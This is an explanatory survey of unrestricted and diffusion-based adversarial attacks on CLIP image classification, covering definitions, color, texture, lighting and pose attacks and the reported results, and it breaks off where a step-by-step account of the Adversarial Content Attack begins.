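# Unrestricted and diffusion-generated adversarial examples against CLIP

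## What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, and how does CLIP choose a label?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Given a photograph and a list of category names, it can pick the name that fits best, even for categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. For images, the usual method is to change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. An unrestricted adversarial example has no such limit. The attacker may turn a red car blue, change noon to dusk, or create the whole picture with an image generator. The attack works if the model mislabels the object but a person still names it correctly.

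Without a limit on how much an image may change, a computer can no longer check by itself that the image still shows what it showed before. Most of the difficulty in defining unrestricted adversarial examples comes from this.

### From two encoders to one label

CLIP has two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encoder takes images and the other takes text, and their vectors have the same length so that they can be compared. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text. *Mind the Gap* (2022) describes how training on each batch of N image–text pairs raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatched ones.

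No fixed list of categories enters into this. To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The recipe comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the resulting rule as

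$$\underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

where x is the image, φ the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and $t_k$ the prompt for class k. The winning class is the zero-shot label, "zero-shot" meaning that the model has had no training on that set of classes. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, CLIP's zero-shot labels were right 76.2% of the time. The rule always returns something. If the list holds only "cat" and "car", a picture of a dog gets one of those two.

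To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each cosine by a scale factor and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. The scale factor is itself a product of training, and it ended up at 100. Suppose, then, that a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.27 with the dog prompt and 0.25 with the cat prompt, and that there are no other classes. The scaled scores are 27 and 25, and the probability of "dog" is

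$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

An attacker now changes the picture so that the dog cosine falls to 0.24 while the cat cosine stays the same. "Cat" now leads by one point, so CLIP chooses it with a probability of about 73%. The angle between the image vector and the dog prompt's vector has grown by less than two degrees.

A cosine of 0.27 is typical for a good match. *Modest-Align* (2025) gives scaled scores for the image–text pairs of four widely used datasets, and they cluster around 30, which is a cosine of 0.3. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method of grading image captions with CLIP, reports no negative cosines and multiplies the raw values by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. Nearly all cosines therefore fall between 0 and 0.4, and a difference of a few hundredths can decide a label.

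### The pixel budget

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. An L-infinity budget ε is a ceiling on how far any single one of those values may move:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

With ε = 4/255, a common choice, an attacker can raise or lower each color value in the image by up to 4 levels out of 255. The attacker can change all the values at once, and there are 150,528 of them at the 224-by-224 size that common versions of CLIP take. These small changes are more than enough to fool the original CLIP, which Schlarmann and colleagues describe as completely non-robust even at 2/255. They and others have therefore fine-tuned its image encoder on attacks of this kind.

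The L-infinity distance is a poor guide to whether a picture still shows a car. If repainting a car changes a red pixel at (200, 40, 40) to a blue one at (40, 40, 200), two of its three values move by 160 levels, forty times the budget of 4, yet anyone would still see the same sort of car in another color. Raising ε enough to allow the repainting doesn't help, because even a smaller budget of 128/255 lets an attacker turn any photograph into a uniform gray rectangle, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

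A small norm bound is convenient because the modified image keeps the original's correct label, so nobody has to check it. Defense papers for CLIP still rely on this. *TAME* (2026) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model and an L-infinity budget, and *ATAC* (2025) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also treat an attack as a small perturbation under a norm bound.

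### Where the unrestricted definition came from

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put the old definition and the new one side by side. They write f(x) for the classifier's label, o(x) for the label from an "oracle" that stands for human judgment, and $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of images that look realistic to people. In the old definition, an adversarial example lies within ε of some test image that the classifier gets right, has the same true label, and gets a different label from the classifier. The new one is much shorter:

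$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

There is no distance in it and no starting image. Every old-style adversarial example also belongs to this set, so the new notion strictly contains the old. (The name took a while to settle: in earlier drafts Song and colleagues wrote "Generative Adversarial Examples".)

Their own oracle was a crowd of paid online workers. Five people labeled each image and the majority decided, with an "N/A" option for images that did not look legitimate or fit no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels, so the method works for easy images. They also tested a conventional attack with a larger pixel budget. Against a digit classifier proven to resist small changes, this attack had to change pixel values by up to 0.31 of the full range to succeed about as often as their generated digits did.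 When people saw one of these altered digits beside a real one, they picked out the altered one 92.9% of the time. The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still picked them out 76.8% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Around the same time, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) used the name for a proposed contest. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and attackers, with full access to its code and weights, would submit any picture they liked. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle and the model confidently gave the other answer. Abstaining would not count as an error, but the model would have to label at least 80% of a set of clean images correctly, so it could not win by always abstaining. A defense that survived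 90 days would take the large prize. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) allowed photography, 3D rendering, image compositing and generative models, and excluded a bird riding a bicycle as ambiguous. The contest seems never to have got past its warm-up round, in which defenders faced three fixed attacks.

Later work kept the unanimity rule, at least as an ideal. The rule works well for birds and bicycles because Brown and colleagues chose two things that nobody confuses. Most later attacks use ImageNet, which has more than a hundred dog breeds among its classes, and a panel of ordinary people would not be unanimous about many of them.

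### "Natural" has no formula

Written as optimization problems, the bounded and the unrestricted attack differ only in their constraint. Let L be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the true label y shrinks. The bounded attacker solves

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

and the unrestricted attacker solves

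$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \text{ is natural and } o(x') = y.$$

A computer can check the first constraint instantly, but there is no formula for the second. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents an attack that uses an image generator and that other papers often compare against, writes the second constraint in plain English inside its equation, requiring that the image "is natural". Its algorithm limits how far the attack may move the generator's internal representation of the photo, adds a mild penalty for pixel distance, and otherwise relies on the generator to keep the image natural. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it doesn't define "natural", so another paper can make a different choice and solve a different problem under the same name.

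Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, complain of this imprecision and propose something that researchers can test. They start from a photo with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The altered version counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- the label that people most often give it is the one they most often gave the original;
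- the model's label differs from that one;
- people's average rating of how modified it looks is within a tolerance Δ of their rating for original images.

They set Δ to 0.2 in their experiments. The comparison is with the dataset the photo came from, so an altered ImageNet picture may be as blurry and badly lit as ImageNet pictures tend to be. An image can still qualify if the attack limits changes in a generator's latent space, as Chen and colleagues' attack does, because the pixels remain free to change.

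The definitions differ most on whether the image must look unmodified. Suppose someone tints a photo of a crow bright pink and CLIP labels it "bicycle". All of Brown and colleagues' judges would say "bird", so the image would win in their contest. Fazlija and colleagues would reject it if raters noticed the tint. Under Song and colleagues' definition, whether it counts depends on whether a pink crow "looks realistic", which is unclear.

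The right meaning of "unrestricted" depends on what the attacker needs, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already sorted attackers this way in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Some attackers must make changes that nobody can detect when comparing the image with the original. Others may change a given picture as much as they like if its content survives ("content-preserving"), supply any picture that a person would take as real ("non-suspicious"), or supply any picture with certain content, such as a cat ("content-constrained"). The least restricted attackers may submit any image. The pink crow is content-preserving but highly suspicious. The various meanings of "unrestricted" share only three conditions: a person labels the image correctly, the model does not, and there is no small limit on pixel change.

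### Editing, generating and finding

Three different activities fit that description. One is editing a given photo. If the edit changes a meaningful property such as color, weather or material but keeps the object's class, it is usually called a semantic attack. The edited photo can be compared with the original, which makes it easy to check whether the edit caused the error. Fazlija and colleagues limit their definition to this case for that reason.

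An attacker can also have a generator produce a new image, as Song and colleagues did. There is then no original, and the "true" label is at first the one the attacker asked for, although the image may show something else.

An attacker can also look for an unmodified photo that the model already mislabels. Brown and colleagues call this guess-and-check and count it as an attack, and it also fits Song and colleagues' formula. Such photos are common. At 76.2% accuracy, CLIP gives nearly a quarter of ImageNet's photos a label other than the official one, though some official labels are debatable. These are genuine errors, but they are weak evidence of whether an attacker can produce an error on a picture of their choosing.

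The phrase "natural adversarial example" can confuse readers because papers use it differently. It originally meant unaltered real photos. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) acknowledge that origin in *VENOM* but use the phrase for images generated from random noise, and they note that other papers use it for unrestricted examples in general.

Most recent editing and generating attacks use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. Training mixes noise ε into a real image $z_0$ to get $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks toward zero as the step number t grows, and teaches a network to predict ε from $z_t$. The trained network can then remove noise a little at a time, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a gradual refinement of coarse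 structure into fine detail. Stable Diffusion, which both Chen and colleagues and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues use, works on a latent, a compressed representation of the image, and takes a text prompt as guidance. Starting from fresh noise generates a new picture. To edit an existing photo, one can run the steps backward to find the noise that would regenerate it, then alter that noise slightly.

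### What the attacker knows, and how papers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the image would shift the output. This is a realistic assumption for any system that uses CLIP's weights unmodified, because OpenAI published them. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but papers differ on what access remains. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes attackers who can query the model and read its answers. Chen and colleagues allow no access to the target. The attacker instead builds the image on a different model, called the surrogate, and the attack transfers if the image also works on the target. Their ten ordinarily trained target models are all conventional ImageNet classifiers, and none is a CLIP model. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label, and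 untargeted if any wrong label is enough.

Attack success rates need careful reading because papers define them differently. Suppose CLIP labels 762 of 1,000 photos correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel half of those, 381. The 238 photos it already mislabeled stay wrong. Fazlija and colleagues count only the photos that CLIP labeled correctly before the attack, which gives a success rate of 50%. Chen and colleagues count all misclassified images, which gives 61.9%. Robust accuracy, the share of all images still labeled correctly under the attack, is 38.1%. If the attack left every photo unchanged, its success rate would be 0% by the first definition and 23.8% by the second.

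Generated images make this worse because there is no error rate from before the attack to subtract. The nearest equivalent comes from Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, who had Stable Diffusion draw pictures from ImageNet's class names with no attack. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, labeled only 40% of them correctly. Part of the reason is that names like "drake" and "black widow" have more than one meaning, so the picture may show the wrong thing. After they dropped the labels that had led to misclassification, 466 of the 1,000 remained and accuracy rose to 72%. More than a quarter of the pictures would still count as successful attacks, although no attack was made.

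In their untargeted tests, Song and colleagues kept only images that the classifier already mislabeled, and their success rate is the share of those that human workers assigned to the intended class. Their 88.8% against one certified digit classifier therefore measures how often people saw the intended digit in the misclassified images, and it isn't comparable to a misclassification rate. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, for example, list "CLIP score" among their measures of image quality, so the term's appearance in a results table doesn't mean that CLIP was attacked.

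## How can color, texture, shape or lighting alone change CLIP's label?

The simplest unrestricted attacks edit a photo with a hand-written rule, such as one that shifts its colors, bends its outlines or moves the light source. The attacker then searches for settings that make the model err. Researchers developed most of these attacks between 2018 and 2022 on ordinary image classifiers, and the evidence on CLIP is uneven. Changes in lighting and viewpoint have made some CLIP models lose more than four fifths of their correct labels. Color attacks built on other models have lowered CLIP's accuracy by only a few percentage points, and nobody seems to have published a test of the best-known texture and warping attacks on CLIP.

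### Turning the color wheel

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, started from a finding in psychology: people name objects by their shape more than by their color. They describe each pixel by its hue H (the position on the color wheel), its saturation S (how colorful it is) and its value V (the largest of its red, green and blue values), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation of every pixel, and leaves V alone. With F for the classifier, the problem is

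$$\min_{\delta_H,\,\delta_S} |\delta_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} H' = (H+\delta_H) \bmod 1 \\ S' = \mathrm{clip}(S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1) \\ V' = V \\ F(x') \neq F(x). \end{cases}$$

The modulo brings the hue back to the start after a full turn of the wheel, and clipping keeps the saturation in range. The attack keeps the saturation shift small because a large one makes the picture gray or garish. Each trial draws a random hue shift from the whole wheel and a random saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and slowly widens. The search stops at the first wrong label or after 1,000 trials. The attacker needs to see only the model's label.

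On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, this search cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue was enough to cause an error. The accuracy of a network trained to withstand small pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, while a network trained on color-shifted images kept an accuracy of 69.1%.

Changing just two parameters can produce a large pixel distance. A pixel's three color values lie between V(1 − S) and V, so rotating the hue can change a value by as much as V × S. The red car pixel from the previous section, (200, 40, 40), has a V of 200 levels and a saturation of 0.8. Rotating its hue a third of the way around the color wheel makes it green, (40, 200, 40), and changes two of its values by 160 levels. To stay within a limit of 4 levels on this pixel, the attacker could rotate the hue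 by only 1.5 degrees.

The number of parameters limits the directions in which an image can move, but not how far. For a photo with 150,528 color values, hue and saturation shifts trace out a two-dimensional surface in a 150,528-dimensional space. The L-infinity budget allows each value to change by at most 4 levels, which defines a tiny box around the photo in that space. Most of the surface lies far outside the box, so a model can be robust to every change within the box and still fail on the surface, as the pixel-robust network did.

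*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends the idea to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. It replaces the random draws with gradient steps that stay within a fixed interval for each property.

### Keeping the colors believable

A uniform shift changes every pixel's hue by the same amount, so a shift that suits a car may turn the driver's face green. V also doesn't match perceived brightness well. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same V, but yellow looks much lighter. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) called Hosseini and Poovendran's images unrealistic. Later color attacks differ mostly in how they address this lack of realism.

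In ReColorAdv, the attack that Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) present in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, a single function f maps each color to a new color, and every pixel goes through it: $x'_i = f(x_i)$. Pixels that start with the same color end with the same color. This preserves edges and shading, which is why a large change can be hard to notice. Laidlaw and Feizi store f as a grid of points in color space and interpolate between them. Each grid point may move only a limited distance along each color axis, and a penalty makes neighboring points move together, so that if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too. Writing g for a grid point and N(g) for its neighbors, they minimize

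$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f,x) + \lambda \sum_{g}\sum_{h \in N(g)} \big\|(f(g)-g)-(f(h)-h)\big\|_2$$

where the first term falls to zero once the classifier errs. They minimize it by gradient descent, which takes white-box access. They also measure color in CIELUV, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. The same attack in ordinary RGB left bright green artifacts. ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet-32, to 3.0%. Converting every image to grayscale first was no remedy, because it lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

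A single color map still changes a face and a sandy beach of the same color in the same way. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) makes the change depend on what the pixels show. A segmentation network first finds people, vegetation, sky and water. People keep their colors, while vegetation, sky and water may take only colors from ranges based on what human volunteers considered natural for them. The rest of the picture may take any color, on the assumption that viewers don't expect a given wall or car to be a particular color. Lightness stays fixed, so each region needs only two numbers, one on a green–red axis and one on a blue–yellow axis. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) explains that the attacker picks these numbers at random within the permitted range.

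Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, thought such rules too cautious because they keep images natural but make attacks transfer poorly to other models. Their attack takes realistic color distributions from a public image dataset and searches near each one for a version that fools the surrogate. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, they reported average gains of 15.0 to 32.9 points over earlier attacks.

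How natural the results look is debatable. In *ObjectAdv*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran Natural Color Fool against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photos. It succeeded on 89.9%, but the altered photos had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.7 decibels, or a typical error of about 47 levels per color value. When they counted only images above 22 decibels (an error of about 20 levels), the success rate fell to 1.6%. They attribute the attack's success to visible distortion. But the filter measures pixel distance, so it would also reject a photo in which a large red car had been flawlessly recolored.

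### Texture, colorization and small warps

Bhattad and colleagues presented two attacks that are harder to write as a formula. The first, cAdv, uses a colorization network, which takes a grayscale photo and a few color hints and fills in the rest. The attacker takes the initial hints from the photo's true colors, then adjusts them by gradient descent until the recolored photo gets a wrong label. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), cAdv groups pixels by color and alters the groups with relatively high entropy, where many colors are plausible. The network was trained on real photos, which is supposed to keep the result natural. With 25 or 50 hints, cAdv fooled three ImageNet classifiers on 99.78% to 100% of images. In *ObjectAdv*'s test, the average ratio for cAdv's images was 24.9 decibels. Without the quality filter, 97.3% of images fooled ResNet-50,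 while 78.6% both fooled it and passed the filter.

The second attack, tAdv, transfers texture from another image. Its objective is the sum of two terms, one for matching that image's texture (weight α) and one for reaching the wrong label (weight β). In the main setting α is 250 and β is 0.001, so the attack relies mostly on matching texture. The source of the texture also matters. To get a merganser (a kind of duck) labeled as an umbrella, the attacker can take texture from a random photo, a random photo of an umbrella, or the umbrella photo most similar to the duck. Bhattad and colleagues used the last option for their main results.

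Shape attacks leave the colors alone and move the pixels. The original one, stAdv, comes from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. It gives each pixel i of the new image a small displacement (Δu_i, Δv_i), which says where in the old image to fetch its color, and blends the nearest old pixels if the spot falls between them. The attacker minimizes a loss for the wrong label plus a multiple of

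$$\mathcal{L}_{flow} = \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_i-\Delta u_j)^2 + (\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2}$$

where N(i) holds the neighbors of pixel i. The formula is zero when the whole picture slides by the same amount and grows when neighboring pixels go different ways, so it favors smooth bending. This is not a low-parameter attack: a 224-by-224 image has 100,352 displacement values. It can still produce a large pixel distance from a small movement. If a black edge on a white background moves by one pixel, the pixels it crosses change by 255 levels, the largest change possible.

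Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. No published work appears to test whether stAdv or tAdv changes CLIP's zero-shot label.

### Color changes on CLIP

For the color attacks there are figures. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, took 1,000 ImageNet photos, ran five attacks on a small conventional classifier called MobileNet-v2, and gave the results to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with 1,000 class names to choose from. (The name describes the image encoder: a vision transformer, size "large", that cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels.) Xue and colleagues report the share of all images that CLIP got wrong, including the 30.6% that it got wrong before any attack. Converted into accuracy, their results are:

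| Color attack, built on MobileNet-v2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 60.3 |
| cAdv | 60.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61.8 |
| ReColorAdv | 65.2 |
| ColorFool | 65.8 |

The oldest and crudest of the five attacks was the most effective against CLIP, though it beat cAdv by only half a point. The figures hardly change with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Diffusion-based attacks were considerably more effective in the same test.

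These losses are small by the standards of the field. Natural Color Fool's images, built on the same MobileNet, raised ResNet-50's error rate from 7.0% to 66.3%, but CLIP's only from 30.6% to 38.2%. Xue and colleagues never ran the color search on CLIP itself, so these results don't establish that CLIP resists recoloring. A hue search that stops as soon as MobileNet mislabels the picture yields an image that barely fools MobileNet, and there is little reason to expect it to fool a very different model. The table covers only attacks made without any knowledge of CLIP. An attacker who could query CLIP a thousand times per photo, as Hosseini and Poovendran queried VGG16, would probably do better.

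Some evidence suggests that CLIP depends on color where color is informative. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) describes a test of CLIP-RN50, which uses a ResNet-50 image encoder, on fruit in unusual colors. CLIP tends to confuse a yellow eggplant, for example, with other yellow things such as lemons. The model labeled 81.02% of the standard test photos correctly and 51.25% of the oddly colored ones. Richer text prompts raised these figures to 85.63% and 55.09%, but the gap stayed at about 30 points. Nobody optimized the colors against the model, so this is a test of ordinary robustness rather than an attack. Fruit is also close to a worst case for color, since color helps people tell a lemon from a lime. The researchers collected the color variants as a separate test set, which may differ from the standard one in other ways.

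The confusion may arise because CLIP does not firmly link a color to the thing that has it. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which CLIP named the color of an object or its background in simple images. In most conditions, it was right 70% to 99% of the time. But when a colored object was on a black, white or gray background, CLIP named the background's color correctly only 5% of the time and otherwise gave the object's color. When the object was black, white or gray and the background was colored, CLIP mostly gave the background's color. If a strong color anywhere in the picture pulls the image vector toward that color's name, an attacker may not need to recolor the object. This is a guess, because the tests used color words rather than object labels.

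### Lighting

Earlier attacks on conventional classifiers also used lighting. *ALA* (2022) describes an attack that changes only lightness, through an adjustable filter. The early version kept pixels in the same order from darkest to lightest, but its success rate was about 10% below that of other white-box unrestricted attacks, so the later version dropped this constraint. Other attacks cast shadows or spots of light on traffic signs.

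The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) of Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, targets CLIP directly. It puts N lamps into the scene, and describes each by a position $(x_i, y_i)$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$. The light at a point z is

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right),$$

a sum of soft round glows. With three lamps, the attack has twelve parameters. A diffusion model called IC-Light then redraws the photo under that light. To choose the twelve numbers, Liu and colleagues use an evolutionary search: draw 20 lighting setups from a bell-shaped distribution, score them, shift the distribution toward the best, and repeat up to 200 times. That makes up to 4,000 relit versions of each photo. The search uses CLIP's similarity scores but no gradients. Its loss adds a penalty on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference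 that compares a neural network's features instead of raw pixels, and another penalty that keeps the lamps apart.

The test set was 300 photos in 30 categories from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and CLIP chose among COCO's 80 object names. Besides OpenAI's model, Liu and colleagues tested three that other groups had trained in the CLIP manner. A year later, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used the same photos and models to test a different attack, a single colored triangle of light. The accuracies, in percent, were:

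| CLIP variant | Original photos | Random relighting | ITA | Colored triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 | 11 |

The most useful check on ITA is random relighting, which places lamps without any search. This alone causes about half of the accuracy loss on OpenCLIP and Meta-CLIP and 26 of the 42 points lost on OpenAI's model. Some of that loss may come from the generator rather than the lighting, because the generator redraws every relit photo and can alter details. Relighting also makes the photos look much less natural. GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues used as the judge, gave the originals 3.65 on a four-point scale, the randomly relit photos between 2.24 and 2.56, and the ITA photos between 2.11 and 2.17. Liu and colleagues describe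 the attack's naturalness as competitive, and the older shadow attack did score about the same or lower while lowering CLIP's accuracy by at most 16 points.

ITA's results may also understate how vulnerable CLIP is. The loss, as Liu and colleagues write it, applies the softmax to raw cosines and leaves out CLIP's scale factor of 100. Without that factor, all 80 labels get nearly equal probabilities, so the search lowers the correct label's score relative to the average label's. To change CLIP's answer, the search has to lower that score below the highest-scoring wrong label's. If the code follows the formula, a loss that compared the correct label with the highest-scoring wrong one could well change CLIP's answer more often.

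The triangle attack has nine parameters: two for position, one for size, three for color and three angles that fix the corners on a circle. Zhao, Hu and colleagues blend the triangle into the photo at 50% opacity and limit the circle's radius to a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square photo. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the best settings of each generation and mutates them at random, tries up to 50 settings in each of 200 generations. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 44% when the algorithm minimized the probability of the right label, and 29% when it minimized the logarithm of that probability and also rewarded a more even spread of probability over the other labels.

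Larger models held up better under ITA, but EVA-CLIP, which lost 14 points under ITA, lost 62 under the triangle attack. The digital version of the triangle is more like a tinted sticker than light, because the algorithm can choose any color, including black, and a half-transparent black triangle darkens what is beneath it, which a lamp can't do.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues also tested real light. They held a paper cutout and a colored plastic sheet in front of a flashlight to project a colored triangle onto household objects, and filmed for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. For individual videos, they report the share of frames that each model mislabeled. OpenAI's CLIP had done worst on the digitally edited photos, but under real light it had lower failure rates than EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP. Its attention maps, which show the regions that influence the label, stayed mostly on the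 object.

*Light as Deception* (2025) describes a related attack that uses ChatGPT to generate a plausible light color and direction, applies the light with IC-Light, and then optimizes both the settings and the lighting reference image.

### Viewpoint

Turning an object changes its outline but not what it is, and this can change CLIP's scores even without an image generator. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes a test in which three toy figures, an elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus, were rotated on a turntable in front of a camera. The similarity scores that CLIP ViT-B/32 gave to ten text descriptions changed by statistically significant amounts as the figures turned. The study measured changes in the scores, which may not have been large enough to change the label.

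Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for poses that do change CLIP's label. Their attack, AdvDreamer, has six parameters: three for the object's rotation, two for its position and one for its size. Starting from one photo, the program cuts out the object, fills in the background behind it, builds a rough 3D model of the object, turns it, and uses a diffusion model to put the object back into the scene with suitable shadows. AdvDreamer uses the same kind of evolutionary search as ITA, which needs only scores from the model under attack. To keep the pictures plausible, each round also uses a separate network that rates realism. Ruan and colleagues trained this network on 120,000 images with scores from GPT-4o that volunteers had checked.

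The experiment used 300 ImageNet photos from 30 categories, with ImageNet's class names as the possible labels. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 correctly labeled 98.0% of the originals, 62.6% after random changes of pose and 18.0% at the worst pose the search found. Accuracy fell about as far with much larger image encoders, from 94.4% to 15.3% for ViT-L/14 and from 96.4% to 18.7% for ViT-G/14. The attack also transferred to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, where images built on OpenCLIP cut accuracy from 85.3% to 29.7%. That is a far bigger effect than any of the color attacks had on ViT-L/14, although the surrogate here was itself a CLIP model.

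As with relighting, random pose changes already lower accuracy by about 35 points, and part of that drop may come from a crude 3D model instead of the pose. There is some reason to suspect this, because accuracy was lower when the images looked less realistic. GPT-4o rated the attack's images at about 2.5 on a five-point scale for both realism and physical plausibility. Without the realism network, the ratings fell to 1.60 and 1.39, and accuracy on poses drawn from the search's final distribution fell from 54.0% to 48.6%.

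Ruan and colleagues met this objection by re-creating the poses with real objects. They photographed 12 common objects, ran the search on the photos, and filmed each object in the pose the search found, producing 3,807 video frames. OpenCLIP labeled all the natural photos correctly, all the digitally altered ones incorrectly, and 51.3% of the video frames correctly. Pose alone can therefore cause many errors, but about half of the digital attack's effect disappeared with real objects. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to the camera and to the gap between generated and real images. Slight errors in the angle may matter as much, because a person turning a real object by hand is unlikely to match the center of the search's final distribution of poses exactly. In the ImageNet test, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 18.0% at that center but 54.0% on poses drawn at random from the distribution.

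## How does an attacker use a diffusion model to edit a photo until the label changes?

A diffusion model can change a photo's color, texture and shape together, whereas a hand-written rule can change only one kind of property, such as the hue of every pixel or the position of a lamp. The model's output also tends to look real because it learned from real pictures. Attackers use diffusion models in two main ways. They can work out the noise from which the model would regenerate a given photo, alter that noise slightly, and generate a new image from it. Or they can take an image editor that follows written instructions, such as "make it in snow", and adjust how strongly it follows the photo and the instruction in each part of the picture. In both cases, a classifier's gradient guides the changes.

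The best-known attack of each kind dates from 2023, and the main experiments for both used ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Replacing the classifier with CLIP takes only a small change to the loss. Several later attacks use CLIP, but they are designed to mislead chatbots that accept images, and their experiments measured the chatbots' responses rather than CLIP's label.

### Turning a photo back into noise

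At one common setting, Stable Diffusion's latent $z_0$ for a 256-by-256 photo is a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position, or 4,096 values in place of 196,608. A widely used sampler called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) generates pictures without drawing any fresh random numbers along the way. At each step, it subtracts the noise that the network predicts, which gives an estimate of the clean latent, and then puts back slightly less noise than there was before:

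$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-e_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1}=e_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+\hat z_0\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

Here $e_t=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the predicted noise and $\hat z_0$ is the estimate of the clean latent. The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so the process can run in reverse. DDIM inversion replaces t − 1 with t + 1 in the second formula, starts from the photo's latent and adds predicted noise until it reaches $z_T$, which looks like pure noise. The result is approximate because an exact reversal would need the network's prediction at $z_{t+1}$, the latent the attacker is trying to compute. The method uses the prediction at $z_t$ instead, and smaller steps reduce the resulting error.

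A text prompt complicates this. To make a picture match its prompt C closely, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

This is classifier-free guidance. With w = 1, the formula reduces to the prediction with the prompt. Stable Diffusion's default is w = 7.5, which multiplies the first prediction by 7.5 and the second by −6.5, along with any errors in them. Small inversion errors then add up over the steps and can leave visible artifacts in the regenerated photo.

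### Adversarial Content Attack, step by step

Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) is the attack that Chen and colleagues built on Stable Diffusion. It goes as follows:

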